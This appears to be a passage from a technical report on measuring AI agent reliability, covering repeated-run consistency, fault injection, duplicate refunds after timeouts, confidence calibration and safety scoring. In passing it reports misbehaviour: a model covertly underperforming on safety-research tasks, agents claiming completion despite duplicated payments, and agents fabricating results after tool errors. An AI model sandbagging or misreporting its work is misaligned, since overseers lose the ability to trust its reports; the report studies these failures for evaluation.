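Suppose an agent handles the same refund request twice. In one run, it verifies the customer, opens the booking, reads the fare rules and pays the refund. In the other, it reads the rules before opening the booking, which the policy allows. The first score is 1 because the mix of actions is the same. The second score is 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions.

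If a third run skips the identity check but otherwise follows the first, the divergence is about 0.14, so the score for the mix is 0.86. One deletion out of four gives 0.75 for the order. By the order score, this dangerous run is closer to the sound first run than the harmless second run is. A tester can use these scores to detect that an agent varies its route, but needs rules about required steps to judge whether the variation matters.

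Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each resource the tester divides the standard deviation over the runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and calculates

resource consistency = e^(−average ratio)

If four refunds cost 10 cents each to process and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents. Their ratio is 1, which gives a score of 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs for this measure, so that cheap early failures don't distort the result.

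Rabanser and colleagues combine the consistency of outcomes, steps and resources into one score with equal weights. For a refund agent, it is better to keep the three scores separate, because consistent resource use could otherwise offset inconsistent refunds. Varying the steps can be an advantage in open-ended work, and they suggest leaving the step scores out of the total in such cases.

### More runs or more tasks

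With extra runs, a tester can measure the agent's performance on these particular tasks as precisely as they like. Extra runs help much less in estimating how the agent would do on the airline's requests in general, since it might do better or worse on requests outside the test.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks drawn independently from a wider population and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

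variance = τ²/M + w/(M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks, and w is the average within-task variance, p(1 − p). Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

Their simulated example has 20 tasks, each run 20 times, and an average score of 48%. The correct standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5 points, overstating the precision by a factor of almost three.

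The formula also changes how agents A and B compare. Agent A scored 60% on its ten tasks and would presumably do so again if they were rerun. But its success rate varies as much as possible from task to task, so as an estimate of its performance on other requests, the 60% has a standard error of about 16 points. Agent B's results vary from run to run but hardly at all between tasks, so its average has a standard error of about 8 points, even though A is more consistent across runs.

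Real agents seem to lie between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks for an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet, from five runs of 87 tasks. With those figures, running each task five times instead of once reduces the variance of the average by about 17%, while doubling the number of tasks halves it. The variation within tasks was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

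A tester who only wants average accuracy should spread a fixed budget over as many tasks as possible. Measuring consistency requires repeating tasks, and estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs of each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs a single coding task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model and grades the finished work on a continuous scale. This shows how widely results vary on that task, but not on others.

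### How many runs a comparison needs

When two agents attempt the same fixed tasks, the differences between tasks affect both, and the noise between runs decides how small a difference the tester can detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures match the standard formula

runs per agent = 15.7 × σ²/d²

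where σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs and d is the difference to detect, both in percentage points. One "run" here means one pass through all the tasks. At their median σ of 1.5 points, a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs per agent, 2 points take 9, and 1 point takes 36.

Those numbers apply to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Noise averages out less on a smaller benchmark. If results on each of the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench varied as much between runs as results on the coding tasks, σ would be about 6.6 points, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take 28 runs per agent. Five runs of 26 tasks can reveal only large differences between agents.

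The airline needs a different calculation when it wants assurance about one kind of request. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of only 55% would achieve that about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate below 95% at the same level of confidence, the agent needs 59 successes in a row. To rule out a rate below 99%, it needs 299. The usual standard error formula doesn't work here, because it gives zero after a perfect record.

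Sometimes the measure of success is itself noisy, as when agents run a simulated business and are scored on their final net worth. In *Business Arena* (2026), 35.2% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.893, where 1 would mean that the differences in the averages came entirely from the models. Averaging ten runs raised this only to 0.944. All the runs used the same simulated market, so the ranking might change in a different one.

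### Separating the judge's noise from the agent's

If a model judge grades the runs, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the judge. Suppose an agent succeeds every time, but the judge wrongly rejects 10% of its runs at random. The agent's estimated pass^5 would average 0.9⁵, or about 59%, instead of the true 100%.

A tester can measure how much a judge's grading varies by having it grade the same run records several times. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-ToolSandBox*, using a benchmark of 258 tasks that require agents to read images and call tools. Over three gradings of the same records, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When they repeated the entire test three times, with new runs and a new simulated user, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6.

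Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise are small, which is fair for comparing average scores. But the judge also grades each new run, so the second pair of figures includes the judge's noise, which could account for much of the total. For Kimi, the total was lower than the judge's share, which can only be chance and shows how rough an estimate from three repetitions is. Opposite changes on individual tasks also cancel out in an average, as they did in *ComponentBench*. A tester who reports pass^k should therefore count how often the judge changes its verdict on the same record.

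Repeated grading doesn't reveal mistakes that a judge makes every time. To check for these, Ma and colleagues compared the judge with three human experts on 100 runs. The judge rejected 12 of the 44 runs that most of the experts had passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that most had failed.

### What repeated runs have shown

In the broadest comparison of consistency across models, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 sound airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They note that using temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

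Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models. The newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks, which fits the slow overall gains in reliability. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, which offers a limited set of tools, than on GAIA, where they can search the open web. Their use of tokens and other resources also varied more on GAIA.

Across runs, the agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of weak planning, but part of the gap follows from the formulas. The order score can never be higher than the type score, because any change in the mix of actions also changes the sequence, while actions can be reordered without changing the mix. Only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents. Some tasks, such as a refund, also have several valid orders, and switching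 between them is not a sign of bad planning.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Another possible reason is that weaker models more often fail the same task on every run, which counts as consistency. The researchers give this second explanation for the models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

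Other studies report pass@k and pass^k directly. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten runs per task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times per task on OSWorld. Two studies from autumn 2026 cover newer models. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, three attempts at each of 97 industrial data analysis tasks.

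| Agent and benchmark | k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 with the Agent S3 harness, OSWorld | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| 13 models, DMAIC-Bench (range) | 3 | 23–37% | 10–29% |

The rows have different tasks and values of k, so they don't form a ranking. The gap between the columns is the share of tasks on which an agent could succeed but might not. For DeepSWE-preview it is 37 points. The same study shows that a single run can be misleading. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and developers often announce improvements of that size.

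GPT-6 Astra is a clear exception to the pattern of inconsistent agents. It passed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, failed six in all five, and passed the other two in four of the five, for an outcome consistency of 0.97. Its average success rate was 87.2%. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have passed only about half of them in all five runs.

The same model doesn't do equally well on all tasks. In DMAIC-Bench, an agent has to check its data at each stage and decide from the result whether to continue, switch to another analysis or stop. On the 18 tasks that required a switch, 11 of the 13 models did not succeed on all three attempts at any task, and the best model did so on only two tasks. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks, the agent continued with an analysis that its own check had ruled out. These agents would score high on outcome consistency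 on these tasks because they fail almost every time.

Training can make an agent more consistent. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on 507 business tasks. Average success rose in all five areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, and so did the estimates of pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. But pass@5, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds, showed no statistically significant change, and pass@20 was almost identical, so the training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes complete.

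Some inconsistency starts with the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the grader expected, and ran three models again:

| Model | pass^3, original instructions | pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions also raise the average success rate, so a higher pass^3 does not by itself mean the agent is more consistent. Dividing pass^3 by the average success rate gives a rough check on this. All three agents succeeded more often, but only GPT-5 and Claude also became more consistent by this measure. The ratio rose from 0.79 to 0.85 for GPT-5 and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Claude, but slipped from 0.70 to 0.69 for Kimi.

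To test such changes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared each task's results with and without the change. McNemar's test uses the number of tasks that began to pass every time (b) and the number that stopped doing so (c). Its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Kimi's net gain of nine tasks was not significant. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also reflects smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two. On this test, Kimi's average improvement of 0.14 successes per task was significant.

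## Testing with faults, changed tools and reworded instructions

Repeated runs under fixed conditions show how much an agent's behavior varies on its own. In real use, the conditions vary too. A payment service may time out, a supplier may rename a field, and customers may word the same request differently. A tester can cause such disturbances on purpose and compare the results with undisturbed runs of the same tasks.

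### How to disturb a run

The tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools, which can block a call or alter a reply. Rabanser and colleagues used this method for two of their three disturbances:

- For faults, each tool call had a 0.2 probability of going wrong. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% refusals because of too many requests and 15% network failures. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies.
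- For changed tools, the program renamed fields and parameters, changed date and time formats, and wrapped replies in an extra layer. "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. The program translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the airline's database worked as before.
- For reworded instructions, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations.

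*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that a given fault rate per call affects long tasks more than short ones. With fault rate λ and n calls, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − λ)^n. At a rate of 0.2, that is 49% for three calls and 89% for ten. Reusing the same random seeds for every agent makes the comparison fairer.

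The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) aimed some faults at particular tools, but these faults occurred in only 71% to 74% of runs because the agent did not always call the tool. Kraishan excluded the other runs. Including them would have made the agents look robust to faults they never encountered.

Paraphrased instructions need to be checked by hand because they can change the task. Rabanser and colleagues discarded very short paraphrases but do not describe checking whether the others kept their meaning. In one of their published examples, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total", and an agent that took these for hand luggage would fail because of the paraphrase. That example came from a stronger paraphrase setting than the one used for their results. Another example makes the task easier by naming Paris,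 where the original question left the agent to work out the city. The stated purpose of a task should also stay the same. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### The accuracy ratio

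Rabanser and colleagues score each kind of disturbance with the same formula:

robustness = min(disturbed accuracy / undisturbed accuracy, 1)

A score of 1 means that the agent lost nothing. Four invented agents show how the score can mislead:

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with a clear loss | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Weak, with a small loss | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
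| Weak, with no loss | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Middling, with a gain | 60% | 69% | 1 |

The third agent gets a perfect score even though it is useless. The second looks far more fragile than the first, although it lost only 5 points and the first lost 18. A low baseline also makes the ratio more sensitive to a single failure. One extra failure lowers the ratio to 0.67 for an agent that passes 3 of 26 tasks, but only to 0.96 for an agent that passes 24.

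The cap hides the fourth agent's gain, which might be luck or a sign that something was wrong with the undisturbed test. It also lowers scores on average. Suppose faults make no difference to an agent with a baseline accuracy of 60%, but chance puts its disturbed accuracy at 66% half the time and 54% the other half. Its capped scores are 1 and 0.9, so it averages 0.95 instead of 1 even though faults don't affect it.

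It is therefore better to report both accuracies and the number of tasks that changed in each direction. Some tasks will change even without a fault. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value, agreement with a fault-free run stayed within that variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

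### Near-perfect scores and mild faults

On τ-bench, most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored close to 1 for faults and format changes, and scores were also high on GAIA. The models differed much more in how they handled paraphrased instructions. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded refund request still leads to the same few tool calls, while a slight misreading of an open question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

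Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with reworded instructions. The faults may have been too mild. In their published pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With 20% of calls failing at first, an error reaches the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and a run of ten calls has only a 19% chance of showing it any error. In their written description, however, the agent does the retrying, in which case it would have seen many more errors. They also say that their disturbances cover only part of what agents face in use.

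*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) returns errors straight to the agent. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state. Gupta treats reliability as a surface, R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k at rewording strength ε and fault intensity λ. The study used 1,280 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, with two runs per configuration.

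Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the strongest rewording. That rewording also added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so some of the drop may be because the tasks were harder. Gupta also compared ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, in which it also reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for Gupta's finding that rate limits do the most damage is weaker still, with 75 of 80 runs passing under rate limits and 77 of 80 under a mixture of faults.

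Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, and got very different results. They based their faults on 57,240 discussion threads from public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In 91% of the failures in their mix, the tool kept failing until somebody repaired it. They ran two open-weight models in three harnesses on 25 tasks, three times each. The faults cut the average task score, assigned by a model judge, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter one.

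This mix probably errs in the other direction by including too many persistent faults, because people report those more often than faults that vanish on a second try. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile. If a task depends on a tool that never works, even an ideal agent can only say so and stop. A tester should report results for temporary and permanent faults separately, and for permanent ones check whether the agent admitted that it could not finish.

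### Wrong values without an error message

A tool can also return a wrong answer that looks normal. Kraishan gave six models 24 tasks with one fault per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs in which nothing was wrong, so the true detection rate is lower than the measured one. Instructing the agents in the prompt to check every result made no difference.

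*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invented a result even after receiving an explicit error message.

A fix that helps an agent recover from one type of fault may not help with another. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded an agent's real tool replies and replayed them with one of 12 types of fault added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. Adding retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, but its success rate with out-of-date data stayed at 30–40% whatever fix was added.

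To judge such failures fairly, a tester needs to know what the agent could have found out. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though a later tool call revealed the truth in only one of them. Suppose the fare tool reports $310 instead of $240, and the agent relies on that figure. If the agent also opened a booking that showed $240, it overlooked the contradiction. If no tool showed the right fare, it had no evidence of the error.

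### Recovery after an interrupted action

If an agent sends a $240 refund and the call times out, the refund may have failed, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be in progress. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. Gupta's timeouts and those in the Rabanser pseudocode can't test how an agent handles this uncertainty, because the failed call never runs and a retry is always safe.

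Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a test environment of six simulated services for this problem and ran nine models through it. Pairs of identical timeouts differ only in whether the action took effect. A program grades each run against a ledger of every completed action, so a double payment counts even if the agent later reverses it. The six stronger models repeated actions at very different rates:

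| What happened to the action | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Completed | Server error | 8% |
| Completed 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Completed twice | Success | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually looked up what had happened before trying again. This works if the action is already visible, but if the request is still in progress, the lookup finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate. Li proves that lookups alone cannot prevent these duplicates without a known limit on how long a request can take. An agent that always retries a failed refund will also retry a slow one, because the two look the same until the slow one goes through.

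Services can prevent most duplicates by accepting idempotency keys. The agent attaches a unique label to each request, and a service that has already handled a request with that label returns the earlier result instead of acting again. When Li offered keys on every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. By contrast, when the harness retried automatically, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

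An accuracy ratio would miss duplicated actions. In one set of Li's runs with faults, GPT-6 Sol completed the task every time but duplicated an action in 20% of runs. That 20% depends on Li's choice of faults and does not predict how often customers would get paid twice. Across the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their reports would have given a manager little reason to check. Li's instructions asked agents to perform every action exactly once. Removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve.

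Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models by making a write return an error that did not show whether it had taken effect. On average, agents mishandled this in 49.7% of runs, either repeating a write that had gone through or failing to repeat one that had not. Pass rates can miss these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 91.0% with the fault and 90.8% without it, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%. Many mistakes did no damage because the app refused the repeat in 51.2% of the mishandled runs, but an airline whose payment service accepts repeats could charge a customer twice.

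A safeguard against double payment can still leave the airline unsure whether it has paid at all. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through a harness and crashed it at chosen points. The full system, which checked the target's own records after a crash, repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler versions repeated 117. With that check switched off, the harness still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

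### A recovery test for the airline agent

The tester interrupts the $240 refund task at the refund call. The agent needs a tool for looking up refunds, and the simulated payment service keeps a ledger that the agent can't edit.

| What really happens | Sound recovery | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout; no refund made | Look it up, then pay once | The customer gets nothing |
| Timeout; refund made | Look it up and don't pay again | The customer gets $480 |
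| Timeout; refund arrives 90 seconds later | Retry with the same key or, without keys, hand the case to staff | The customer gets $480 |
| Flight cancelled; payment service stays down | Say that the refund is outstanding and hand the case to staff | The agent says the money is on its way |

The timeouts must look identical to the agent in both cases, the one where it should retry and the one where it should not. An agent that always retries or never retries will then fail one of them. *RetryBench* (2026) applies this idea to single decisions by replaying the agent's choice in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw. A retry counts as justified only if the evidence supported it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an empty lookup is not always enough evidence and that an expired key never justifies a retry.

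The tester also decides beforehand which steps the agent may undo. Taking back a second $240 from the customer's card may need a permission that the agent lacks, and a cancelled booking may be impossible to restore if the airline has resold the seat. In those cases the agent should report exactly which steps it completed and which remain uncertain.

The tester lets all pending requests finish before grading, since a refund could otherwise arrive after the count. The results should give separate counts of double payments, missing refunds, false reports and cases handed to staff, because an agent that hands over every case never pays twice but saves the airline no work. Each row of the table needs its own repeated runs, and it again takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

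## Measuring the agent's confidence and the severity of its failures

An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds saves no work if a clerk checks every one, but without any checks, every mistake reaches a customer. The airline can instead have the agent report its confidence in each case and send the low-confidence cases to a person. This helps only if the agent reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The airline also needs to measure how severe the remaining mistakes are, because a failure rate counts a refund that is $5 short the same as cancelling the wrong person's flight.

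### Asking the agent how sure it is

Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence by asking the agent after each task. They showed it the whole conversation again, with questions to consider, such as whether it had met errors or completed every step, and it replied with a number from 0 to 100. Standard interfaces to leading models don't expose the model's internal probabilities, but a second model could read the run and estimate the chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues object to this only because it adds delay and cost, so their claim that asking the agent is the only method available to people who use these interfaces is too strong.

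A tester who wants to use the airline agent's confidence to hold back doubtful refunds should measure the confidence it states before its first write, because by the end of the run the refund has already gone out. Less information is available before that write, and it doesn't yet include, for example, whether the payment service will return an error.

### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose three agents handle the same 100 refund requests, and each succeeds on 54 of the 60 easy requests and 16 of the 40 hard ones, or 70 in all. They differ only in the confidence they report. The flat agent always reports 70%. The sorting agent reports 90% on easy requests and 40% on hard ones. The overconfident agent reports 95% on easy requests and 85% on hard ones.

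Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. The tester groups runs with similar confidence into bins and calculates

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of runs in bin b and N is the total. The overconfident agent is 5 points too high on 60 requests and 45 points too high on 40. The average gap is 21 points, which gives a score of 0.79.

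Discrimination measures whether successes got higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence ranks successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure. The sorting agent's runs form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, of which 1,296 are in the right order and 708 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,296 + 354)/2,100, or 0.79.

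The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Many textbooks leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.)

Suppose a clerk's check costs $20 and always catches a mistake, and a wrong refund costs $100 to fix. A check is worth paying for when the chance of failure is above 20%, so the airline issues a refund without a check if the agent's confidence is above 80%.

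| | Flat agent | Sorting agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Refunds the clerk checks | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds that go out | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $1,400 | $3,000 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting refunds, because any limit makes the airline check all of them or none. The overconfident agent does the most damage if the airline trusts its stated confidence. But once a test shows that the agent is right only 40% of the time when it reports 85% confidence, the airline can easily fix the problem by raising the limit to 90%, which cuts the cost to $1,400.

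The flat agent gets a better Brier score than the overconfident one, even though only the overconfident one can be made useful for sorting. Testers should therefore report AUROC separately.

The AUROC formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, so the flat agent would score 0 instead of 0.5. Ties are likely when agents choose round numbers, so a tester needs to check how the software handles them. Small samples also lower calibration scores. If a bin holds 26 runs with a true success rate of 70%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 7 points.

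### Confidence scores for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but had stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

On the 26 sound airline tasks, Princeton lists a calibration of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-5.2. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.89 and 0.72, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is consistent with 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task, although the paper describes five. If there were only three, its AUROC would be based on 16 failures and could easily be off by 0.1.

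Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate model on GAIA, at 79.2% on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, but its AUROC of 0.57 is the lowest of the 15 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's GAIA page. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and least accurate model at 12.9%, has an AUROC of 0.73, so its confidence would be more useful to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

Rabanser and colleagues credit the better calibration to training that reduces overconfidence, but higher accuracy could also produce some of the improvement. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration score of 0.25 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.85 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 supports the training explanation, because it was consistently underconfident on GAIA. AUROC doesn't have this problem, since an agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5 however accurate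 it becomes.

### Compliance and severity

Compliance is the share of runs that break no rule. For the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each run for exposed personal data, unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into. They weighted each violation by severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) and counted only the worst violation in each run.

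They combine the two measures in a formula based on a classic definition of risk, probability times consequence:

safety = 1 − (violation rate × mean severity of violating runs)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in six of 200 runs, a violation rate of 3%. Four violations are low severity, one is medium, and one is high because the agent cancels a stranger's flight. The mean severity is (4 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/6, or 0.417, so the safety score is 1 − 0.03 × 0.417 = 0.9875.

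The agent's score of 0.9875 looks almost perfect, and the cancelled flight accounts for only 0.005 of the loss. An agent with ten low-severity violations and nothing worse would get the same score. One with twelve would score 0.985, so a buyer who went by the score would prefer the agent that cancelled a stranger's flight. The weights are part of the problem, because they treat one severe violation as equal to four low-severity ones.

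Reporting mean severity separately doesn't solve this. If the agent stopped making the four minor mistakes, its mean severity would rise from 0.417 to 0.75, so the agent would look more dangerous even though it had improved.

In an older set of results for 13 agents, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks one agent third, with a safety score of 0.98 and a mean severity of 0.75. With these weights, the mean can reach 0.75 only if at least half of the violations were high-severity. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96, compliance of 0.936 and a mean severity of 0.6. Five violating runs out of 78 would give these figures, and in that case one or two of the five must have been high-severity.

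The airline should therefore set one limit for severe violations, for example none in the whole test, and another for the rate of minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters, and they treat safety as a hard constraint that allows no deterioration. But their safety score is itself an average, so it can hide rare disasters too.

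Violations have become much less common. Claude 3 Haiku stayed within the rules in 36% of its airline runs, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

### How far to trust the judge

These rates depend on which rules the judge checks. Cao and colleagues, who also counted false statements about policy, found violations in more than a quarter of GPT-5's successful airline runs.

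Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model judge raises reliability concerns of its own, and they leave human validation to future work. Their GAIA results show why that validation is needed. One of the GAIA rules forbids stating false information as fact, yet Claude 3 Haiku got 87% of the questions wrong and still has a compliance score of 0.99. Some of those runs may have ended without an answer, but the judge can hardly have applied the rule to the rest. The published prompt gives the judge the run record and the rules, but not the correct answer.

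The severity scale has problems too. The judge scores each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposed personal data as an example, but the researchers assign these scores the medium weight of 0.5. Only scores above 8 get the full weight. The instructions also don't mention amounts of money, so the judge has no guidance on whether a $240 double refund is a minor error. An airline would do better to write its own scale, with amounts and examples.

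When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correctly flagged violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of violations but also flags 3% of clean runs. The judge will flag about 3.8% of all runs (0.8% correctly and 2.97% falsely), nearly four times the true violation rate.

### What a clean test can rule out

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

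upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent commits no severe violations in 200 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, an airline that handles 400 refunds a day could still face an average of six severe violations daily. Even an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a violation.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
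|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A single violation raises these numbers. The agent with one severe violation in 200 runs has an upper bound of about 2.4% on its severe violation rate, and the tester would need about 4,700 runs in total, without a second severe violation, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Suppose the 200 runs are ten repetitions of 20 tasks. In the worst case, the agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given task, so the repetitions add no information and the upper bound for the airline's requests in general is 14%. The correct bound lies between 1.5% and 14%. With the 26 airline tasks, the worst-case upper bound is 11%, however many times the tester repeats them.

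A run tests a rule only if the agent has an opportunity to break it. If 50 of the 200 runs involve a caller who can't pass the identity check, only those 50 test the rule against serving such callers, and the upper bound is 5.8%. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that reports of failures in use can't give a failure rate unless somebody also records how much the system was used.

They also recommend tests that deliberately provoke rare, severe failures. These tests find faults in fewer runs, but their failure rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

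Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected. If the first agent makes a severe mistake in 1% of runs and the checker misses 10% of mistakes, multiplying the rates gives an uncaught severe mistake in 0.1% of runs. This assumes that the checker is no worse at catching the first agent's mistakes than at catching others. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their error rates can't be multiplied this way.

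Testing also has a practical limit. Rabanser and colleagues mention aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Where an airline can't tolerate even one severe mistake, a refund cap that the agent can't lift gives more assurance than any feasible number of test runs.

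### The overall reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures, apart from safety, into one score:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

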